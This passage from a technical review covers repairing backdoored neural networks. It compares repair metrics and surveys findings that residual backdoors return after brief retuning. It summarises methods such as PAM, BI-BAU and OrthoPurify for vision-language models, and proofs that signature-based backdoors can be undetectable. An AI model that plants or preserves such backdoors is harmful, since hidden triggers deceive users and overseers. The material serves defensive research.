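| APRNN | −88.23% | −0.12% | 11.1% | 90.6% | 88.11 |

SHARPEN does slightly better, but few users would consider the two networks nearly equivalent. One makes about twice as many mistakes on ordinary images as the other, but almost no attacks succeed against it.

Whether SHARPEN or APRNN is the better repair depends on how often triggers occur and how much harm they do. Compared with APRNN, SHARPEN causes about 10.1 more errors per 100 ordinary images and prevents about 11.0 hijacked answers per 100 triggered ones. If both kinds of mistake were equally harmful, SHARPEN would be better only if nearly half of all images carried the trigger. If one image in 1,000 carries it, a hijacked answer has to be about 920 times as harmful as an ordinary error. It may well be when the classifier reads stop signs, but this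 is unlikely when it sorts a photo album. The score gives the two percentages equal weight in every case.

The ranking depends on how much weight accuracy gets. Averaged over the three attacks on VGG16, SHARPEN scores 86.61 and APRNN scores 83.13. If accuracy counted double, APRNN would lead with 82.7 to SHARPEN's 81.3.

A repair that ruins the network can also get a modestly good score. On VGG16 with BadNets, AI-Lancet scored 15.80 although it left the network only about 15% accurate, while CARE changed almost nothing and scored −2.74. The highest score in the table, 118.50, belongs to the INNER result that implies an accuracy above 100%. Such an error is harder to notice in a single score than in the accuracy itself.

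Separate limits on ASR and accuracy would be more informative. Song and colleagues require an ASR of at most 10%, and CARE allows accuracy to fall by at most 3%. By these two standards, neither SHARPEN nor APRNN repaired the VGG16 network backdoored with BadNets, although both scored about 88.

### Easy test cases

Even a good measure is of limited use if researchers apply it only to easy cases. A November 2025 survey by Abad and colleagues covers papers from nine leading security and AI conferences since 2018. More than 73% of the defences were evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10 (and on no other datasets, according to the survey's conclusion but not its introduction), while about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K. None of the five most common test attacks is newer than 2021. About 58% of the defences were tested against an attacker who knew about the defence and adapted to it. Only around 5%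 of the papers reported how long the defence takes to run.

Many papers also omit one or both of the basic measures, ASR and clean accuracy. ASR was reported for about 65% of the defences at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences, but clean accuracy was reported for only 48% and 39%. Some of these defences detect backdoors without changing the network, so accuracy matters less for them, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

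Abad and colleagues then tested 15 defences themselves against the BadNets, Blended, WaNet, Narcissus and AdvDoor attacks. AdvDoor's trigger is a single faint disturbance that works on any image. They used MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, four architectures and poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. The successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time. None of the 15 defences was a pruning repair, so the results are only indirect evidence about localised editing.

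Of the repairs that work on a finished network, NAD worked best. On MNIST, it left an average attack success rate (ASR) of about 10% to 18%, depending on the trigger, and a clean accuracy above 90%. On CIFAR-100, it left an ASR between 20% and 33% at the different poisoning rates, which is a clear improvement but does not amount to removing the backdoor. NAD also lowered the accuracy of networks that had no backdoor. On CIFAR-100, these networks had an average accuracy of about 80% untreated, 68% after NAD and 40% after I-BAU, another repair method. On ImageNet, no repair of a finished network removed the backdoors and kept the classifier usable. Metasift was the only defence that did both, but it sifts the training data before training begins, so it cannot help someone who has downloaded a trained model.

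These results probably understate how well individual methods can work. Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its default settings, and they acknowledge that tuning could have improved several of them. A defender who saw accuracy fall to 0.1% would try a lower learning rate. But tuning for ASR requires the trigger, so a defender without it can't correct the opposite failure, where accuracy looks fine but the backdoor survives.

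In ten repeated runs with BadNets on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but ASR fluctuated strongly for more than half of them. A low ASR in a single run may therefore be due to chance.

### The defender's clean images

Researchers usually take the clean images for a repair from the dataset used to train the network. In *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the images come from elsewhere. They kept the number of images at 5% of the training set and changed only the source. The sources included clean images from the training data, held-out images from the same dataset, copies with altered brightness, synthetic images from a generative model, and similar photographs from ImageNet, reduced to the right size.

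The table shows clean accuracy after repair for a ResNet-type network trained on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets backdoor. The NPD method adds a small trainable layer to filter out the trigger's signal.

| Repair | Held-back images | Altered brightness | Synthetic | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 89.0% | 86.9% | 88.4% | 82.7% |
| NPD | 87.9% | 87.6% | 87.3% | 84.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 88.7% | 88.2% | 86.2% | 76.4% |
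| FT-SAM | 90.2% | 89.7% | 87.8% | 79.7% |
| FST | 86.5% | 86.3% | 85.0% | 77.6% |
| SAU | 86.8% | 87.6% | 88.5% | 79.9% |

ASR was at most 3.2% in all 24 cases, so ASR alone would have shown no difference between the image sources. But accuracy fell by 3.5 to 12.3 points when ImageNet photographs replaced the held-back images. Accuracy suffered far more on TinyImageNet, a harder task, where FT-SAM with synthetic images left an ASR of 0.04% and an accuracy of 15.4%.

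ANP and NPD lost less accuracy than most methods that retrain the whole network. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the smaller changes these two methods make to the weights. This is a point in favour of limited edits, because a method that can change every weight can do more damage when the defender's data is poor.

Repairing with clean images from the training data gave the highest accuracy for every method, but sometimes left the backdoor in place, as when fine-tuning was used against the Blended attack. Wei and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar images move the weights further from their backdoored values. Many published evaluations, including the original tests of ANP, took their clean images from the training set, so a defender who has only the network should expect lower accuracy than they report. The same applies to the class-wise losses that Song and colleagues measured, also using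 clean images from the training set.

As a remedy, Wei and colleagues also propose adjusting each clean image slightly before the repair, by no more than 0.1 in any pixel value, so that the backdoored network becomes more confident of the image's correct label. With ImageNet photographs, this raised accuracy after fine-tuning from 76.4% to 85.1%. In some other cases it raised ASR, by up to a percentage point in the BadNets tests, because images that more closely resemble the training data change the weights less.

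### A minimum set of measurements

These findings justify at least the following measurements for a new repair method:

- ASR and recovered accuracy before and after the repair, with the real trigger, on images that the repair did not use and that don't belong to the target class. A clean network of the same type provides the reference value.
- The number of correct answers lost and gained on ordinary images, overall, for each class and for any groups of people or kinds of image that matter in use, together with the worst-class and tail losses.
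- The same counts after plain fine-tuning on the same clean images, to separate the damage done by the method from the changes that any retraining causes.
- The effect on a network without a backdoor.
- The spread over several runs with different samples of clean images, including at least one sample from another source.
- Results for at least one dataset harder than CIFAR-10 and one clean-label attack.

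Most of these measurements require little extra work. Counting the correct predictions lost in a repair takes only the predictions from before and after it, which anyone who computes clean accuracy at both points already has. Researchers should set a limit for each measure before the experiment and report the results separately, instead of adding them up afterwards.

A defender can also run most of these checks on their own network, except those that need the real trigger. To measure ASR, they have to use a newly inverted trigger and should report the result as an estimate. All of these measurements describe the repaired network in its current state. Only further training, as in the retuning test, can show how easily the backdoor would return.

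## Backdoors that remain after the trigger stops working

A repair can reduce the attack success rate (ASR) to zero and still leave in place the neurons that detect the trigger, as in the earlier example with h2 and h3. Restoring such a backdoor should take much less training than planting a new one.

Suppose a neuron has activation a on triggered images and a weight w into the score for the target class, so it adds w·a to that score. A repair sets w to zero. Somebody then trains the network on a triggered image labelled as the target class. With the usual classification loss, one step of gradient descent raises w by η·(1 − p)·a, where η is the step size and p is the probability the network gives to the target class. The score for that image rises by

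η·(1 − p)·a².

With η = 0.01 and p close to 0, a neuron with an activation of 10 raises the score by 1 point in one step, while a neuron with an activation of 1 raises it by 0.01 points. A clean network has no neuron that responds strongly to the trigger, so training has to create one first.

### The retuning test

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, used this difference in speed to look for residual backdoors. They retrained repaired networks for five epochs on a small set of mostly clean images, then measured ASR again. For CIFAR-10, the set had 1,000 images, and the number carrying the trigger varied depending on the attack, with five for BadNets, one for Blended, two for a clean-label attack, and ten for SSBA, whose invisible trigger differs from image to image. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the sets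 had 1,000 or 2,000 images, of which 10 to 35 carried the trigger.

The tests covered three network architectures and several poisoning rates. On average, networks repaired with ANP regained an ASR of about 82%, and those repaired with FST about 85%. The table shows the results for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training data poisoned. BTI-DBF estimates the trigger and trains the network to correctly classify images that contain it.

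| Network | Mean ASR before retuning | BadNets, after | Blended, after | SSBA, after | Clean-label, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Repaired with the real trigger | 1.3% | 1.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| ANP | 1.5% | 100% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 97.9% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 100% | 100% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.2% | 97.9% |
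| FST | 0.7% | 100% | 99.9% | 85.5% | 90.4% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5% | 100% | 99.8% | 68.6% | 100% |

With the Blended attack, a single triggered image among 1,000 raised the FST network's attack success rate from 0.8% to 99.9%. Its clean accuracy stayed at 93.9%, so a user checking ordinary images would not have noticed the change.

The first two rows are controls. Any network will learn a backdoor from enough triggered images, so a high ASR after retuning is evidence of a residual backdoor only if a clean network's ASR stays low under the same conditions. Min and colleagues note that ten BadNets images would have raised the clean network's ASR significantly, which is one reason they used five. The test therefore works only within a narrow range of image counts, and each new trigger needs its own calibration.

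Repairing a network with the real trigger tests whether any network that once had a backdoor will relearn it quickly, whatever the repair. In this control, the defender adds the real trigger to a tenth of the clean images, keeps their correct labels, and fine-tunes on the whole set. ASR is low after retuning, so a more lasting repair is possible. The trigger detectors may still be there, though. The network was trained to give the right answer when the trigger is present, so it may have learned to counteract the trigger's signal, and retuning would have to undo that training first.

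Min and colleagues' comparison lacks a further control, a clean network that has gone through the same repair. Pruning a network or resetting its last layer might make it quicker to learn any shortcut, including one it has never seen.

There were also exceptions. With only 1% of the training data poisoned, the network repaired with ANP regained just 0.8% on Blended, less than the clean network's 2.8%, but 87% on BadNets. A DenseNet repaired with FT-SAM regained 12% on the clean-label attack. Whether a repair leaves a usable backdoor therefore depends on the attack and the network as well as the method.

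The test requires images with the real trigger, so it is more useful to researchers than to defenders. A similar risk exists in practice, because somebody may download a repaired network and fine-tune it on new data that happens to contain a few poisoned images.

### Distance from the backdoored weights

To explain these results, Min and colleagues examined the networks that lie between the backdoored one and the repaired one. If W₀ is the list of weights before the repair and W₁ the list after it, the networks on the straight path between them have the weights

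W(t) = (1 − t)·W₀ + t·W₁,

where t runs from 0 to 1. At t = 0.5, for example, every weight is halfway between its old and new values. They measured ASR at points along this path.

For the existing repair methods, ASR rose above 20% once backdoored weights made up more than half of the mixture. For the repair that used the real trigger, ASR stayed at 2% or less until they made up more than 80%. Min and colleagues conclude that most methods stop too early, at weights where the trigger no longer works but a little training restores the backdoor. Clean accuracy hardly changed along the path, so clean images provide no signal for moving the weights further.

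This account is plausible, but the path alone is weak evidence for it. Since t is a proportion of the path rather than a distance, t = 0.5 is much further from the backdoored weights for a repair that changed them a lot than for one that changed them a little. Retuning also doesn't have to follow the straight path back. A better test is to move the repaired weights further along the path and see whether the backdoor becomes harder to restore.

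Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), their proposed remedy, does this. It starts from the backdoored network and trains on clean images together with images that carry a trigger estimated by BTI-DBF, all with correct labels. Each update has three steps:

1. Find the direction back to the backdoored weights: D = W₀ − W, where W is the current list of weights.
2. Take a temporary step of length ρ in that direction: W̃ = W + ρ·D/‖D‖.
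3. Compute the gradient of the loss at W̃, but use it to change W: W ← W − η·∇L(W̃).

(At the very start, W equals W₀ and there is no direction, so an implementation has to treat the first update as an ordinary one.)

For example, a weight might be 1.0 in the backdoored network, with the backdoor working whenever this weight is above 0.5. Ordinary fine-tuning might lower it to 0.4 and then stop, because the loss is already low. With ρ = 0.3, PAM computes the loss at 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, where the backdoor still works, so it keeps lowering the weight. It stops only when the weight is below 0.2, because adding 0.3 then no longer revives the backdoor, so ρ acts as a safety margin.

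The table shows averages over the attacks for networks with 5% poisoning.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy before PAM | Accuracy after PAM | ASR after PAM | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 94.6% | 92.7% | 2.2% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 94.1% | 92.4% | 1.2% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161 | 89.6% | 87.8% | 1.4% | 4.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 78.8% | 75.6% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
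| TinyImageNet, ResNet18 | 73.1% | 68.2% | 1.6% | 7.5% |

PAM did far better in the retuning test than the earlier methods, which supports the idea that distance along the path matters. It lowered clean accuracy by around 2 points on CIFAR-10, 3.3 on CIFAR-100 and 4.9 on TinyImageNet, so the loss of around 2% that Min and colleagues give is right only for CIFAR-10. Repairing with the real trigger lowered clean accuracy by only 2.4 points on TinyImageNet.

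A larger ρ makes the backdoor harder to restore but lowers accuracy more. For Blended on CIFAR-10, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the ASR after retuning from 33.3% to 2.7% and lowered accuracy from 94.0% to 93.3%. At ρ = 0.9, the ASR was 0.3% and accuracy was 92.0%. In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, Min and colleagues used 0.5 for two attacks and 0.9 for the other two, but a defender doesn't know which attack was used. Min and colleagues suggest choosing ρ so that clean accuracy stays above a preset minimum, which requires only clean images.

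### A wider retest in 2026

In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the retuning test with ten attacks on a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. Two were clean-label attacks, and two were designed to defeat defences that separate triggered images from clean ones by their activations. The table shows averages over the ten attacks. BI-BAU is their own method.

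| Repair | Clean accuracy | ASR after repair | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 97.0% | – |
| Real trigger | 87.4% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| ANP | 86.3% | 17.1% | 51.4% |
| RNP | 84.6% | 27.2% | 53.0% |
| SAU | 84.4% | 10.8% | 77.7% |
| BTI-DBF | 85.9% | 25.5% | 68.3% |
| PAM | 83.1% | 12.9% | 45.2% |
| BI-BAU | 84.2% | 3.9% | 12.5% |

The results supported the main finding that most repairs left a backdoor that a little training could restore. The averages overstate how much retuning restored, because some triggers still worked after the repair, before any retuning. For example, ANP left an ASR of 97.5% for Narcissus, a clean-label attack. For the six attacks where ANP had reduced ASR to below 5%, retuning raised it to 34.9% on average.

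The results for individual attacks differ sharply from those of 2024. After retuning on BadNets, ANP had an ASR of only 3.6%, compared with 100% in Min and colleagues' test. Heavier pruning may explain the difference, since ANP lowered clean accuracy on this attack by 3.8 points, compared with 0.3 in the earlier test. If so, pruning can remove the structure behind a backdoor when it goes far enough, but with a larger loss of clean accuracy. This is a guess from two networks, and the studies may have differed in other ways.

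PAM did much worse than in the original tests, regaining 58.1% on BadNets compared with 3.9%. Zhu, Wei and colleagues nevertheless list BadNets among the attacks PAM handles well. They attribute its failures on other attacks to the estimated triggers it trains on, because BTI-DBF has difficulty recovering a trigger when the backdoor and normal recognition share features. PAM regained about 70% or more on both clean-label attacks.

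Even the repair with the real trigger had one clear failure, regaining 70.8% on Refool, whose trigger looks like a reflection in a window. Either this repair left much of the backdoor in place, or any network quickly learns to respond to reflections. The results table doesn't include a clean network, which would help decide between these explanations.

BI-BAU came closest to the repair with the real trigger. It first alters clean images so that the backdoored network misclassifies them while their real content stays recognisable. It then trains the network to classify the altered images correctly, and repeats both steps. The training loss includes a term that keeps the weights important for clean images close to their old values, and another that rewards moving away from the backdoored weights:

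1 / (1 + (W₀ − W)ᵀ·F·(W₀ − W)).

The matrix F measures how strongly each weight affects the predictions on the altered images. The term is 1 when no weight has changed and falls towards 0 as the important weights change. PAM also pushes the weights away from W₀, but BI-BAU mainly rewards changes to the weights that matter to the backdoor.

On CIFAR-10, BI-BAU lowered clean accuracy by about six points, compared with four for ANP. On a vision transformer, BI-BAU left an ASR of 19.3% after retuning and lowered average accuracy from 95.2% to 87.1%. Against Blended, the transformer's accuracy fell to 73.0%. BI-BAU also changes weights throughout the network, so its success is not evidence that a localised edit can remove a residual backdoor.

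### Measuring the backdoor inside the network

Another way to look for a residual backdoor is to examine the network's activations without retraining it. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, proposed a score called the backdoor existence coefficient. To compute it, they select the neurons with a high trigger-activated change (TAC) in each layer of the backdoored network. They then run triggered images through the backdoored network, the repaired network and a clean one, and record the activations at those neurons' positions in each.

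For each layer, they compare two networks with a measure called centred kernel alignment. It works out how similar a network's activations are for every pair of images, then checks how well this pattern agrees with the pattern in the other network. Perfect agreement gives 1. If S(D, A) is the similarity between the repaired network D and the backdoored network A, and C is the clean network, the coefficient is

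ρ = average over layers of [S(D, A) − S(C, A)] / [S(A, A) − S(C, A)].

A network identical to the backdoored one scores 1, and the clean network scores 0. For example, if a layer has S(D, A) = 0.8 and S(C, A) = 0.4, it contributes (0.8 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.67.

Zhu, Liang and Wu found high coefficients in repaired networks whose ASR was close to zero, and concluded that the backdoors were dormant. The coefficient was notably high for FST and relatively low for SAU, FT-SAM and I-BAU. They suggested that FST mainly disrupts the backdoor by resetting the last layer, while the other three resemble adversarial training and change the internal activations more.

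A high coefficient doesn't prove that a backdoor could work again. The repaired network is a modified copy of the backdoored one, so the two may respond similarly to the ordinary content of the images as well as to the trigger. If the clean network was trained separately, its neurons have no particular correspondence to the neurons in the same positions in the backdoored network. Both effects would raise the coefficient of a lightly edited network even if nothing usable remained of its backdoor. Computing the same score on clean images would show how much of the similarity is unrelated to the trigger.

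The score can also be negative, as Zhu, Wei and colleagues point out, although Zhu, Liang and Wu give its range as 0 to 1. It is negative when the repaired network resembles the backdoored one less than the clean network does. The score is also unstable in layers where the clean and backdoored networks are nearly alike. If S(C, A) is 0.95, a value of 0.97 for S(D, A) gives a score of 0.4, while 0.93 gives −0.4.

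The coefficient doesn't agree well with retuning results, which provide an independent check on it. FST had the high coefficient, but in the table of Min and colleagues' results, I-BAU regained an average of 98% and FST 94%. SAU also had a relatively low coefficient, yet it regained more than any other method in the 2026 retest. The studies used different attacks, so this is not a direct comparison, but a low coefficient doesn't guarantee that a backdoor will be hard to restore. Computing the coefficient also requires the trigger, the backdoored network and a clean network, so researchers can use it but most defenders couldn't.

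Altered versions of the original trigger have also revived backdoors in repaired networks, but they can cause clean networks to misclassify images too. Averaged over four combinations of dataset and network, altered triggers succeeded 79.3% of the time on the networks that Zhu, Liang and Wu had repaired and 61.7% of the time on clean ones. Only the difference of 17.6 points is evidence of a residual backdoor. This difference ranged from 9 points for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 to 31 points for the same architecture on TinyImageNet.

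### Residual backdoors in vision-language models

In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for residual backdoors in the weights instead of the activations. They mainly studied models that describe images or answer questions about them. The attacker fine-tunes a public model on poisoned data, so the defender can subtract the public weights from the suspect ones to get the whole change, ΔW.

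Their method, OrthoPurify, compares the main directions of ΔW with those of a change made by briefly fine-tuning the public model on 64 clean samples. Most directions match closely. The method treats any that differ by more than 50° as belonging to the backdoor and removes them in one step:

W_repaired = W_backdoored − ΔW·D·Dᵀ,

where the columns of D are the suspect directions. This reduced ASR to 0% in all 24 of the main tests. In a further test on ImageNet classification, it reduced ASR from 95.3% to 0% with no loss of accuracy. Keeping only the suspect directions and discarding the rest of ΔW left a low ASR, so the backdoor also depended on directions that serve the ordinary task.

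Yang and colleagues then compared the sum of squares of the change along the suspect directions before and after each repair. OrthoPurify left at most 17% of it, while the other defences, including Fine-Pruning, ANP and CLP, left at least 93%.

This difference also appeared when they fine-tuned repaired models on 10 to 500 poisoned samples. Models repaired by Fine-Pruning or CLP regained a high ASR with as few as 50 samples, while ASR rose substantially more slowly after OrthoPurify. They made this comparison only on a vision-language model, not an image classifier. They also didn't include a clean model, so it's unclear whether the old backdoor returned or the models learned a new one. OrthoPurify requires the weights from before the attacker's fine-tuning, which the defender has only if the attacker started from a public model.

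### Several backdoors in one model

A network may have more than one backdoor, and a repair aimed at one trigger may leave the others intact. Testing with that trigger would not reveal them. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang and colleagues planted nine backdoors in a digit classifier. The triggers were identical white squares in different positions, all with the same target class. One round of trigger inversion and repair removed only one of the nine backdoors. After three rounds, all nine had an attack success rate below 5%.

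This is expected, because trigger inversion finds only one pattern per class at a time, and repairing that one makes another the easiest to find. But the nine squares looked alike, and three rounds removed all of them, so some rounds must have removed several at once. A white square and a faint overlay might have less in common, so a single round might not remove both.

Backdoors with different target classes can also hide one another from a detector that looks for outliers, just as several backdoor channels can with CLP. Suppose k of n classes are equally suspicious and all the others look equally normal. Each suspicious class then lies

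√((n − k)/k)

standard deviations from the mean. With ten classes, this is 3 for one target class, 2 for two and only 1.53 for three. The cut-off of 2 that Iwahana and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 would miss all three. Neural Cleanse measures distance from the median, which is less sensitive to this effect as long as most classes are normal.

Removing one backdoor from a model can leave another intact. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tested a defence on a text retriever, a model that finds documents relevant to a query. The defence plants a second backdoor and then trains the model to forget it, in the hope that the attacker's backdoor will disappear too. In one version, the second backdoor linked every triggered query to a single document. On 512 training examples, its success rate rose to 100% after planting and fell to 0% after unlearning, but the attacker's backdoor survived.

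The result may not carry over to image classifiers, which learn different tasks from different data. But it does show that completely removing one backdoor from a model does not guarantee that any others are gone. Repair studies seldom test this directly. Researchers could do so by planting two unrelated backdoors in an image classifier, repairing one, and running the retuning test separately for each.

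### What theory says about detection and removal

The experiments do not show whether a better method could find every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some settings no efficient method can, if certain cryptographic problems are as hard as most experts believe.

Their first result applies to any classifier, provided the defender can only submit inputs and see the answers. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist, meaning signatures that are easy to check but infeasible to forge without a secret key. The backdoor activates only on inputs that contain a valid signature. Without the key, a defender can't find any input on which the backdoored classifier and the original give different answers. Someone who can read the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures.

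Another result covers a defender who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simpler kind of model, which computes random features of the input and has only one trained layer on top of them. The attacker draws the features from a secretly altered distribution. Telling these features from honest ones would require solving continuous learning with errors, a problem cryptographers believe is infeasible. If they are right, no efficiently computable score can reliably single out the backdoor's neurons in such a model, because that score could be used to solve the same problem.

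The theorem means that a defender who finds no backdoor can't in general conclude that the model has none. It doesn't cover the convolutional networks in the repair experiments, whose features are learned in training. It also doesn't imply that ordinary attacks such as BadNets are undetectable, since existing methods often detect them.

It may still be possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) for tasks whose correct answers follow a known kind of mathematical pattern. This assumption is about the task rather than the attacker's model, though the model must be accurate on most inputs.

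The simplest case is a linear function, for which f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. Suppose the correct answer is always 2x, and a backdoored model gives 2x everywhere except at x = 7, where it gives 100. To get the answer for 7 without submitting 7 to the model, the defender picks a random number such as 5 and subtracts the model's answer for 5 from its answer for 12. This gives 24 − 10 = 14, which is correct. The defender doesn't need to know that 7 is the trigger, because the inputs they submit are random and unlikely to activate it. They can repeat the calculation with other random numbers in case one of the inputs does.

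The paper develops this idea for tasks that are close to linear or polynomial functions by correcting the answer for one input at a time. For tasks that a few periodic components can largely describe, it shows how to build a new model without the backdoor. Both methods need only the model's answers and don't edit its neurons.

Nobody has shown that recognising objects in photographs has this kind of structure. Adding a random picture's pixels to those of a stop sign doesn't produce an image whose correct label follows from the original two labels, so the method has no relationship between labels to use in its calculation.
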